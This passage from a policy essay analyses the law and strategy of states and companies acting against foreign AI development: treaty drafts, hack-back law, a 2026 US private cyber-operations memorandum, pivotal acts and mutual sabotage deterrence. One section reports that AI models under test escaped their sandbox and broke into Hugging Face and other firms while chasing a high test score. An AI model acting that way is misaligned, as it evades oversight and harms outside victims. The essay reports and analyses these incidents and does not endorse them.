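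The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and add that threats of this scale and speed may require pre-emptive action. But a group of states cannot widen that right for everyone else by agreeing to interpret it broadly. The drafters also cite Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These examples show only that powerful states do such things, and other governments disputed the legality of both bombing campaigns. For action against a country that has left the treaty, the drafters point to the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not authorise force.

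The UN Security Council could solve much of the legal problem, since its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists, whether or not they had joined the relevant treaties. It could impose limits on AI training in the same way and authorise force against violators. The United States and China would presumably vote for this if they had already agreed on a treaty setting those limits, but Russia, France and the United Kingdom also hold vetoes and would still have to be persuaded.

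### When the accused state helps to judge

The two drafts differ most in who reviews an attack. The book's version has an Executive Council of 15 members, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. If State A has a seat, it can vote on whether its own attack was justified, but if all members vote, eight can rule against it.

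In the November draft, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to any decision. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, the Council could not find the attack unjustified without an American vote, and China would have the same protection. The Council's review would therefore work only against other states, although the United States and China are the most capable of carrying out such attacks.

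Neither draft requires an accused member to step aside, and the drafters do not answer this objection directly. They defend the smaller Council on practical grounds, arguing that the United States and China lead in AI, that a treaty without either would fail, and that fewer members can adapt the rules faster. The notes to the book's draft also concede that governments may not trust a more centralised body to resist its most powerful members.

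Unanimity does less damage in the treaty's rule on training runs. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² operations, so either can block one, which is the safer result if the drafters are right about the danger. Unanimity is more harmful for surprise inspections of suspected sites. The Council must approve these unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

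Requiring the accused to step aside would not be enough, because in a Council of two the victim would then be the only judge. The review would need outside members, like the impartial body that Buchanan and Keohane proposed. Their idea of a deposit could also be adapted, with computing power as the deposit. The book's drafters mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, as a possible barrier to withdrawal. If an independent panel controlled such switches instead, it could shut down some of the computing power of a country that carried out an unjustified attack.

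### State A under Article XII

Suppose State A and State B have joined the treaty. The company's chips would have to be in a declared facility, and State B would have to try to keep them apart from other kinds of computers. The banks' and hospitals' computers might therefore be in a different building, which would make sabotage and bombing less dangerous to civilians.

If State A suspects an illegal training run in the second month, it can demand an explanation. State B has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. State A can then ask for an inspection, and if the Executive Council agrees, State B must open the site within 24 hours. Apart from the time the Council takes to decide, the process could take about a week. State A might then have better evidence than its spies could gather in months, which is the treaty's greatest advantage over the general law.

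If the inspectors found a run above 10²⁴ operations, State A would not have to show that anyone planned to attack State A. It could impose sanctions, and if those failed or there was no time for them, it could sabotage the run or bomb the building. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. State B would have promised not to retaliate against a "measured" action, but would probably deny that the bombing was measured. If the two states were the United States and China, they could settle that question under the November draft only if both agreed.

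The treaty might not help State A at all if the company had finished training before the treaty took effect. The drafts allow people to keep using existing models, and ban only further training of them above 10²³ operations. A system that can run major cyber operations is not a superintelligence under the treaty unless it could also destroy humanity. State A originally feared that the company would deploy such a system. Article XII would give State A no right to prevent that, so it would have to rely on the ordinary rules of self-defence, countermeasures and necessity.

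If State B never joined, Article XII would protect State A only from the other parties. They could not impose sanctions on State A for a bombing that met the treaty's conditions. State B could still treat the bombing as an armed attack, respond with force and ask its allies outside the treaty to help.

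## What companies may do against other actors' AI

State A's companies could act against the developer in State B without waiting for their government. The international rules on force, intervention and countermeasures bind states, so a company acting on its own does not breach them. National law still applies and gives the company wide freedom to withdraw its own service but almost none to access or disrupt anyone else's computers.

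### Refusing to serve a customer

In most countries a company may choose its customers, within limits. Its contract with a customer may require it to give notice before closing the account. A company that dominates a market may break competition law if it cuts off a customer to weaken a rival. The European Union applies this rule more strictly than the United States. Sanctions can require a company to refuse service, while other laws penalise it for refusing. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, for example, lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign restrictions that the Chinese government considers discriminatory.

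Competition law is stricter when companies refuse service jointly. State A's three largest cloud providers could each decide independently to close the developer's accounts, but if they agreed to do it together, they might be running an illegal boycott, even if all three sincerely feared the system. An order from State A's government would largely protect them, but the refusal would then also be the government's act.

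### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amnesty International describes a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft reviewed the allegations, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had ended certain cloud-storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

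Smith based the decision on Microsoft's rule against providing technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He wrote that the company had applied this rule in every country for more than two decades. Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft had trouble establishing the facts because it also promises not to look at its customers' content. Its reviewers worked from its own financial records, emails and internal documents, which showed that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A cloud provider that keeps this promise may need a leak to learn that a customer is breaking its rules.

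Microsoft's refusal probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to the *Guardian* report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft acted seven weeks after that article. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Losing the AI services may have hindered the unit more than losing the storage, but nobody has published evidence either way.

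### Anthropic's limits on owners and uses

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its models if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not sell them, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to assist China's armed forces or train competing systems.

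A test based on ownership is easy to apply because the supplier only has to check company records, not what the customer is doing. But it is crude, because it cuts off a Chinese-owned translation business in Singapore that has done nothing wrong. It also lets through a Singaporean-owned business that secretly works for the Chinese army, at least until someone discovers this.

The US government blacklisted Anthropic over a dispute about how the Pentagon could use the company's models. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also offered to help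 the Pentagon move to another supplier without interrupting military operations.

The Pentagon argued that the law, not its suppliers, should determine what the armed forces may do. This is a serious objection to the ban on surveillance, because legislators and courts have a better claim than a software company to set the limits of government power. It is a weaker objection to the ban on autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer when a product is likely to fail. In either case, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May, including OpenAI and Google. It also cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, which suggests that Anthropic did not object to military or intelligence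 work in general.

### Rivals that train on a model's outputs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers for distillation. Anthropic responded with better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and warnings to other laboratories. It also said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

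A company that closes a fraudulent account is refusing service. It could also leave out the reasoning behind its model's answers, which withholds something useful but deceives nobody. Deliberately giving suspected distillers wrong answers goes further, because the company would be poisoning a rival's model, though without entering the rival's systems. It would also harm any honest customer whom its software mistook for a distiller, and it might commit a crime if the answers included code meant to damage the recipient's computers. A company has little reason to take these risks when it can close a suspicious account and reopen it after a mistake.

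The companies chose their targets, and limited the harm, in different ways:

| Refusal | How the company chose its target | Limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | By use: mass surveillance of civilians | Ended only specified services |
| Anthropic and Chinese-owned customers | By ownership | No general exception for harmless uses |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | By use: domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Offered help with changing supplier |
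| Anthropic and distillation | By conduct: collecting outputs in bulk to train a rival model | Aimed to keep answers equally good for ordinary customers |

A test based on use or conduct can treat American and Chinese customers alike, so it is easier to defend against a charge of double standards than a test based on ownership. But each company interpreted and enforced its own rule, and in the distillation case the company was also protecting its own business. A refused customer can go to another provider, which limits the harm from a bad decision but also the effect of a good one, as Unit 8200's reported move to Amazon suggests. Companies could make refusals more effective by coordinating them, but that would take away the customer's alternatives and increase the companies' risk under competition law.

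### Why hacking back is usually a crime

A company under attack may want to disable the attacker's computers. This is a form of "hack back", which generally means taking action on someone else's network, according to Lawfare. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to send code that intentionally damages one. The Act has no exception for victims, and bills to create one, first introduced in Congress in 2017, have never passed. A separate 2015 law lets companies defend their own networks but, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*, does not allow retaliatory malware or secret entry into an attacker's systems.

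Other countries have similar laws. An American company that disabled a server in Germany could face prosecution in both countries, and permission from the US government would not protect it from prosecution in Germany.

The ban protects bystanders. Criminals often work through computers they have hijacked without the owners' knowledge, as Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) points out. A bank that traces an attack to its apparent source and wipes that machine may destroy an uninvolved school's records.

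Companies can lawfully disrupt attackers by going to court. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained orders that let it take over internet addresses used by criminals. The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation* mentions Microsoft's work with the US Justice Department against Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data. A judge sees the evidence before anybody acts, but the order may have no effect in a country that does not recognise the court's authority.

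### When a state answers for a company

If a company breaks into a foreign data centre on its own initiative, its home state is not normally responsible under international law. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's text makes the state responsible if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 5, the state is also responsible when a company exercises governmental authority granted by the state's law, such as running a prison. Article 11 makes the state responsible for conduct it later adopts as its own.

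A state's control over a private actor has to be close to make the state responsible for what that actor does. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that even a decisive American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, and in selecting their targets, would not make the United States responsible for abuses the rebels committed. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a large defence contract does not make a government responsible for everything an AI developer does.

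However, State A cannot avoid the rules by using a contractor. If its officials tell a security company to corrupt a training run at State B's data centre, the act counts as State A's own. If the company acts on its own initiative and State A's officials knowingly let it continue, State A may instead have breached its duty to control its own territory.

### The memorandum of August 2026

In March 2026 American officials denied that they were planning to use companies for cyberattacks. Thomas Lind, of the Office of the National Cyber Director, ruled out letting companies hack back, The Record reported. He also ruled out issuing "letters of marque", modelled on the licences that once let private shipowners attack enemy vessels.

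On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies break into foreign criminals' computers, either to spy on them or to disrupt or destroy them. The companies may act only for the government, under contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets these conditions:

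- The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. It must not be "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated" under one's direction.
- Two directors, one from each department, must review every operation, and the company needs their written approval before it acts.
- The operation stays under federal control. A company that goes beyond its approved limits, for instance by entering a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.
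- The directors may not approve an operation with a "critical outcome", meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.
- The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The bond resembles the deposit that Buchanan and Keohane suggested for states that want to use preventive force. But a million dollars is a small sum for a large contractor, and the company loses it for breaking its contract, not for harming the wrong people.

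Federal control is meant to keep the companies within American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has directly ruled on whether this exemption protects a private company working for an agency (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). A company's defence should be stronger the more closely officials direct its operation.

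The same control makes the United States responsible for the operation under international law. On the African Union's strict view of sovereignty, simply entering a criminal's server in another country without that country's consent would be unlawful. The memorandum requires the programme to respect America's international obligations, but does not settle whether getting that consent is one of them.

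The memorandum also tells officials to assume that a group is not a state body unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. It excludes only groups that belong to a government or work wholly under its direction, so a gang that takes some jobs from Russian intelligence and robs banks the rest of the time is still an eligible target. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats all groups associated with a state as off limits, which is broader than the memorandum's wording.

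Some criminal gangs have links to state security services. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting criminal hackers in the breach of Yahoo. One of those hackers also broke into other systems for his own profit. According to the US Treasury, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp gang also worked for the FSB.

In the law of armed conflict, an attacker who doubts whether a building is military must treat it as civilian. The memorandum's presumption has the opposite effect, since doubt about a group's links to a government makes the group eligible for attack. The memorandum is only an instruction to American officials, so it cannot bind anyone else. If a contractor disables a server that turns out to belong to Russian intelligence, the presumption will not affect how Russia responds.

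### AI as a target and as a weapon

The administration designed the programme to target fraudsters and ransomware gangs. Under a similar programme in State A, State B's developer would not qualify as a target, because training a model to sell is not a crime against State A. If a gang rented the finished system to rob State A's banks, State A's contractors could attack the gang's accounts and servers.

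It is less clear whether a foreign laboratory that distils American models could be a target. The memorandum does not define cyber-enabled crime, and an official might argue that a laboratory commits it by opening thousands of accounts under false names. An attack on the laboratory would go far beyond the programme's stated purpose, but the definition of a target does not clearly exclude such a laboratory.

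Participating companies could also use AI to carry out operations. Just Security finds nothing in the memorandum that rules out AI agents, systems that do long tasks with little supervision. Just Security proposes eight safeguards, including tests on simulated networks, a way to shut the agents down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower choice of targets.

Cooper and Chertoff warn that if an agent went beyond its approved task, it would be operating outside government supervision, so the company could lose its protection under American law. The United States might still be responsible to the country whose computers the agent damaged, because a state can remain responsible for an operation under its effective control even if its instructions were ignored.

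### The argument over private cyber operations

Supporters want private firms to add capacity. CSIS cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States over $20 billion a year, and notes that some companies have intelligence capabilities close to those of a state. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported the view within the administration that hiring such firms would free the intelligence agencies and armed forces for work only they can do. CSIS also hopes the programme will bring in smaller, more inventive firms and help deter hostile governments.

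Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity in Barack Obama's White House, saw a possible advantage in the unclear line between criminals and spies, because the Russian government would have to either leave an operation against a known gang unanswered or admit its ties to the gang. But he told Defense One that the consequences would be much more serious if a company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake.

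The programme may also be slower than its supporters hope. CSIS acknowledges that separating criminals from state agents can take months, and by then it may be too late to act. The presumption saves some of that time but leads to more mistakes. CSIS would instead give companies a list of approved targets and begin with a small pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. This would be much safer than disabling servers, because an agency can return money it took from the wrong person.

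Critics worry about liability and retaliation. The public text does not explain who is responsible if a company follows an approved plan that rests on false intelligence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks how companies will be protected if an approved operation damages a third party's systems. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber official, warned that Russia could retaliate against participating companies. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* expects an escalation to harm even companies that never joined. It also asks when a criminal group that has bought politicians, as American officials allege of scam centres in Southeast Asia, should count as state-controlled.

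Other governments could copy the programme. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for national defence 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. This is weak evidence of a reaction, because governments rarely draft such laws in two weeks. Whatever prompted the revision, the US government would find it hard to object in principle if China adopted the same rules and decided that an American company was committing crimes against Chinese citizens.

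The operating procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still filling leadership posts and had not decided how to pay participating companies or what protection to give them. Later that month, Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) raised the same doubt about protection in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

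The programme's directors must send their first report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director by 8 February 2027. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that Cairncross, who held the cyber post when Trump signed the memorandum, was leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House is also reorganising its cyber teams.

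### When the intruder is another company's AI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards relaxed. The models escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* explains that the models were trying to get a high score on the test.

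Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew its source, and investigators seem to have taken about a week to trace it to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. The security company CrowdStrike had been helping OpenAI investigate the models' actions from early in its response, and by 29 July two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were also assessing the models' behaviour. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had compromised three companies' systems during tests because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

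A victim may do almost anything on its own network to stop such a system. It can disconnect servers, cancel stolen passwords, delete the intruder's programs and save the evidence. Hugging Face had trouble even with this, because safeguards on the AI tools it used blocked part of its investigation, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). A developer that refuses all hacking requests also refuses victims who need to analyse an attack. Developers could avoid this by approving security teams in advance.

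The victim may not break into the developer's computers to switch the system off. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes no exception for runaway AI, and pleading necessity would be risky because in 2001 the US Supreme Court questioned whether federal courts can accept that defence when Congress has not written it into law. The August memorandum would not have helped Hugging Face either, since it covers only foreign criminal groups and OpenAI is an American company.

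This restriction probably did Hugging Face no harm. During the week of uncertainty, it could not have known whom to attack. The models had also affected other companies, so the machine the intrusion seemed to come from might have belonged to another victim. Once OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, it had strong reasons to stop them itself. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* describes a more ordinary difficulty: victims may have to notify clients, insurers and regulators before they know whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

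The rule is much harder on a victim whose attacker cannot or will not stop. Suppose State B's developer loses control of its system, which then breaks into a hospital company in State A. The company can ask the developer to switch off the system, or ask State B's courts to order a shutdown. If neither responds, the company is still not allowed to enter the data centre. It has to take its evidence to State A's government, which can demand that State B stop the attacks and may be able to take countermeasures if State B does nothing. That could take days, while the hospitals are still under attack. Developers could shorten the delay by staffing an emergency line and agreeing in advance to suspend a system when a victim shows good evidence of an intrusion.

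A victim may also seek compensation afterwards. Ballard Spahr thinks that a company that disables safeguards on a capable model and leaves it connected to outside networks could be liable under the CFAA for recklessness. That is plausible but far from certain, because the provision requires intentional access to the victim's computer as well as reckless damage, and Mondaq notes that nobody at OpenAI intended to break in. OpenAI would probably also cite the Act's exclusion of civil claims for negligent software design, so an ordinary negligence claim might be more promising. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a similar gap in Britain, where it is unclear whether recklessly releasing a harmful system is, or should be, a crime.

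Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first praised OpenAI's cooperation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026) rather than suing. He later asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the models had done and to commit $100 million (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). Publishing the record could help other companies more than the money would, since they could use it to recognise similar intrusions sooner.

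### One developer against all the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky has considered a far larger intervention, a "pivotal act", in which the first company to develop a sufficiently advanced AI uses it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin". He expected that once one group could build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others soon could too. If the most careful group built a safe system and did nothing with it, a less careful group would soon build a deadly one. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop that group, so the careful group would have to use a powerful AI against the others while it was still ahead. Yudkowsky's example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He used it to give a rough idea of how powerful the AI would have to be, and did not recommend doing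 it.

The argument depends on some large assumptions, including that governments will not act in time and that the developer can control an AI strong enough to disable every competitor, although nobody would have tested the developer's safety methods on such a system before. Yudkowsky himself thought that developers were nowhere near able to control such an AI. If he is right, an attempted pivotal act could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

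Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same year that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. If a company plans to disable its competitors by force, the competitors have a reason to work faster, hide their progress and refuse to cooperate on safety, and governments have a reason to seize the company before it acts. Critch also argued that even if the world needs a decisive change in how it controls AI, a single developer does not have to impose it. A developer could instead use its AI to demonstrate the danger convincingly, and leave elected governments to decide what to ban and how to enforce it.

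People who favour a pivotal act reply that governments respond badly even to clear warnings, noting that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. This is a fair reason to doubt that a demonstration would be enough, but it does not make a secret decision by one company any safer. The unilateralist's curse would apply fully, and the developer that acted might simply be the one most confident in its own AI. Burning the world's GPUs would also be a crime almost everywhere, and countries whose hospitals and armed forces lost computers might well retaliate against the developer's home state, even if that state had not approved the act.

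Article XII of the draft superintelligence treaty partly addresses Critch's objection by giving governments the power to intervene, though each government could still act on its own judgment.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The aim was to avoid a final race that left no time for safety. Because the leading project would accept the help, this would not be an intervention, and nobody would have a reason to retaliate.

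The promise has its own weaknesses. Competition law might restrict an agreement between two leading developers to stop competing, and a third developer could carry on. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough to deserve its help. Two leading developers that had both made the promise would keep competing if each believed itself the more careful.

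## Whether restraint can hold without a shared international order

The United States, China and Russia do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and each can veto enforcement action by the Security Council. If State A and State B are powers of this kind, no outsider can make them follow a rule on intervention. They might still follow some rules, because each can hurt the other.

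### How a rule can hold with no enforcer

Game theorists analyse this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose State A and State B have a rule against sabotaging each other's AI, and each decides every year whether to keep it. Four quantities matter:

- *T* (temptation) is what a state gains in a year when it breaks the rule and the other keeps it.
- *R* (reward) is what each gets when both keep it.
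- *P* (punishment) is what each gets when both break it.
- *δ* (delta) is the value a government places on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if the government is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon.

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Suppose also that each state keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then breaks it every year. A state that always keeps the rule gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A state that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* in every later year, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the rule is at least as good if

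*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, *δ* must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for a government to keep the rule. A government with a *δ* of 0.9 gets 30 from keeping the rule and 14 from breaking it. A government with a *δ* of 0.3 gets about 4.3 from keeping it and 5.4 from breaking it, so it breaks the rule.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the "shadow of the future" in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In one of his examples, First World War units that faced each other for weeks often avoided killing, against their commanders' wishes. But the condition only makes restraint possible and does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

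Secrecy makes restraint harder. If the victim takes *k* years to discover the sabotage and respond, the cheater collects *T* in each of those years, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the same payoffs, *δ* must be at least 0.71 if this takes two years and 0.84 if it takes four. State B would notice a bombed data centre at once, but it might never learn that someone had corrupted a training run.

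### When one side expects to win for good

The calculation also assumes that the victim can still retaliate next year. Let *w* be the chance that a state that breaks the rule wins for good, getting *T* every year without punishment. The condition is then *δ*(1 − *w*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). A government with a *δ* of 0.9 would keep the rule if *w* were 0.4 but not if it were 0.5, and above 0.5 no government would be patient enough to keep it.

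Fear of losing has a similar effect. If State A thinks State B's system will end the contest next year whatever State A does, it has little to gain from the promise of future cooperation. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". His administration uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, and he may have meant only that AI is important. A Chinese planner who took him literally would have less reason to rely on American restraint.

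Theorists of preventive war call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". A state whose power is growing can promise not to exploit it later, but once it is stronger it may have no reason to keep the promise. Its rival may therefore attack while it still can, even if neither government wants a war and both have accurate information. Fearon doubts, however, that AI could disarm a nuclear power.

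Suppose State A and State B divide benefits worth 100 a year. If State A attacks now, it can expect 60 a year, less 15 a year for the lasting damage of the war. If it waits, State B's new system will leave it with only 10 a year from next year. With a *δ* of 0.9, attacking is worth 450 to State A. Waiting is worth at most 190, even if State B gives up its whole share this year to prevent an attack. State B could promise more in later years, but State A would have no reason to believe that promise. But if the lasting damage of a war were more than 41 a year, State A would do better to wait. Nuclear weapons can keep the peace in this way even when power shifts quickly.

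On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" or regime change there, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Beijing might believe him and still worry about what a later administration would do with a superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would bind the United States once it had such an advantage. One possibility is to build AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to create a model without this safeguard. Washington might not want to limit itself this way, and Beijing would need a way to check the safeguard inside a secret system.

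The commitment problem does not always lead to war. As *Superintelligence Strategy* notes, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Delaney also points out that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because it would lose trade in a confrontation and might expose American cities to surviving Chinese missiles.

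### The argument for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who now runs Meta's AI work) propose MAIM, a regime of mutual sabotage meant to prevent anyone from gaining permanent dominance. They reason that if State B tries to build superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including State A. If State B keeps control, it may be able to dominate State A. State A therefore has a strong reason to disable the project before State B finishes it. They expect State B to foresee this and not make the attempt.

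The argument depends on sabotage being easier than defence. Frontier training needs very large sites that missiles can reach. Moving them underground would make construction three to five times slower and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site before it opened. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that great powers are already in this situation and need no treaty to create it.

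They are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. If this made research ten times faster, developers would get a decade of progress in a year, and a small lead could become a decisive one.

The ladder of responses has five levels:

1. **Espionage** against a developer's staff, devices and buildings.
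2. **Covert sabotage**, such as stealing model weights, degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattacks** on data centres or their power plants.
4. **Physical attacks** on the same targets, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities**, including attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose ways to make the standoff safer. Rivals should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They should develop more methods of cyber sabotage, to reduce the need for missiles, and build large data centres away from cities. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site complies, could distinguish a recursion from ordinary commercial services. States could agree not to fortify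 their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. They should also keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue regimes, which may not respond to threats.

In the repeated game, MAIM is meant to reduce *w*. If a bid for superintelligence had an 80 per cent chance of permanent victory, no promise of future cooperation could prevent it. If rivals could stop three out of four otherwise successful bids, the chance would fall to 20 per cent, and a government with a *δ* of 0.63 or more would do better not to try.

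MAIM also changes which act counts as a violation. Under existing law, State A would probably act wrongfully if it kept sabotaging State B's training runs until State B banned such systems. Under MAIM, State B commits the violation by seeking dominance, and State A's sabotage is the penalty.

### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. AI progress is gradual, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch, so they expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which a developer advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

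In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to this and other criticisms. They propose a recursion as a red line and deny that a threat has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. Delaney accepts that vague threats can deter. But states can easily stay far from blacking out the American power grid, whereas every AI developer has commercial reasons to automate more of its research each year, and a vague threat gives it little help in deciding where to stop.

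Rivals may also be unable to see how far along a project is. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground sites and training spread over many locations, which would worsen the observability problem described in AI Frontiers. David Abecassis, a co-author of the November 2025 draft treaty, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments would fear a rival's breakthrough even without MAIM, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could make them act on that fear more often.

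Escalation is a more serious objection. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might doubt that China would carry out its threat of sabotage. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any sabotage and harden its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this option risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states escalate gradually to leave time for negotiation, but this helps only if neither government has publicly promised not to back down.

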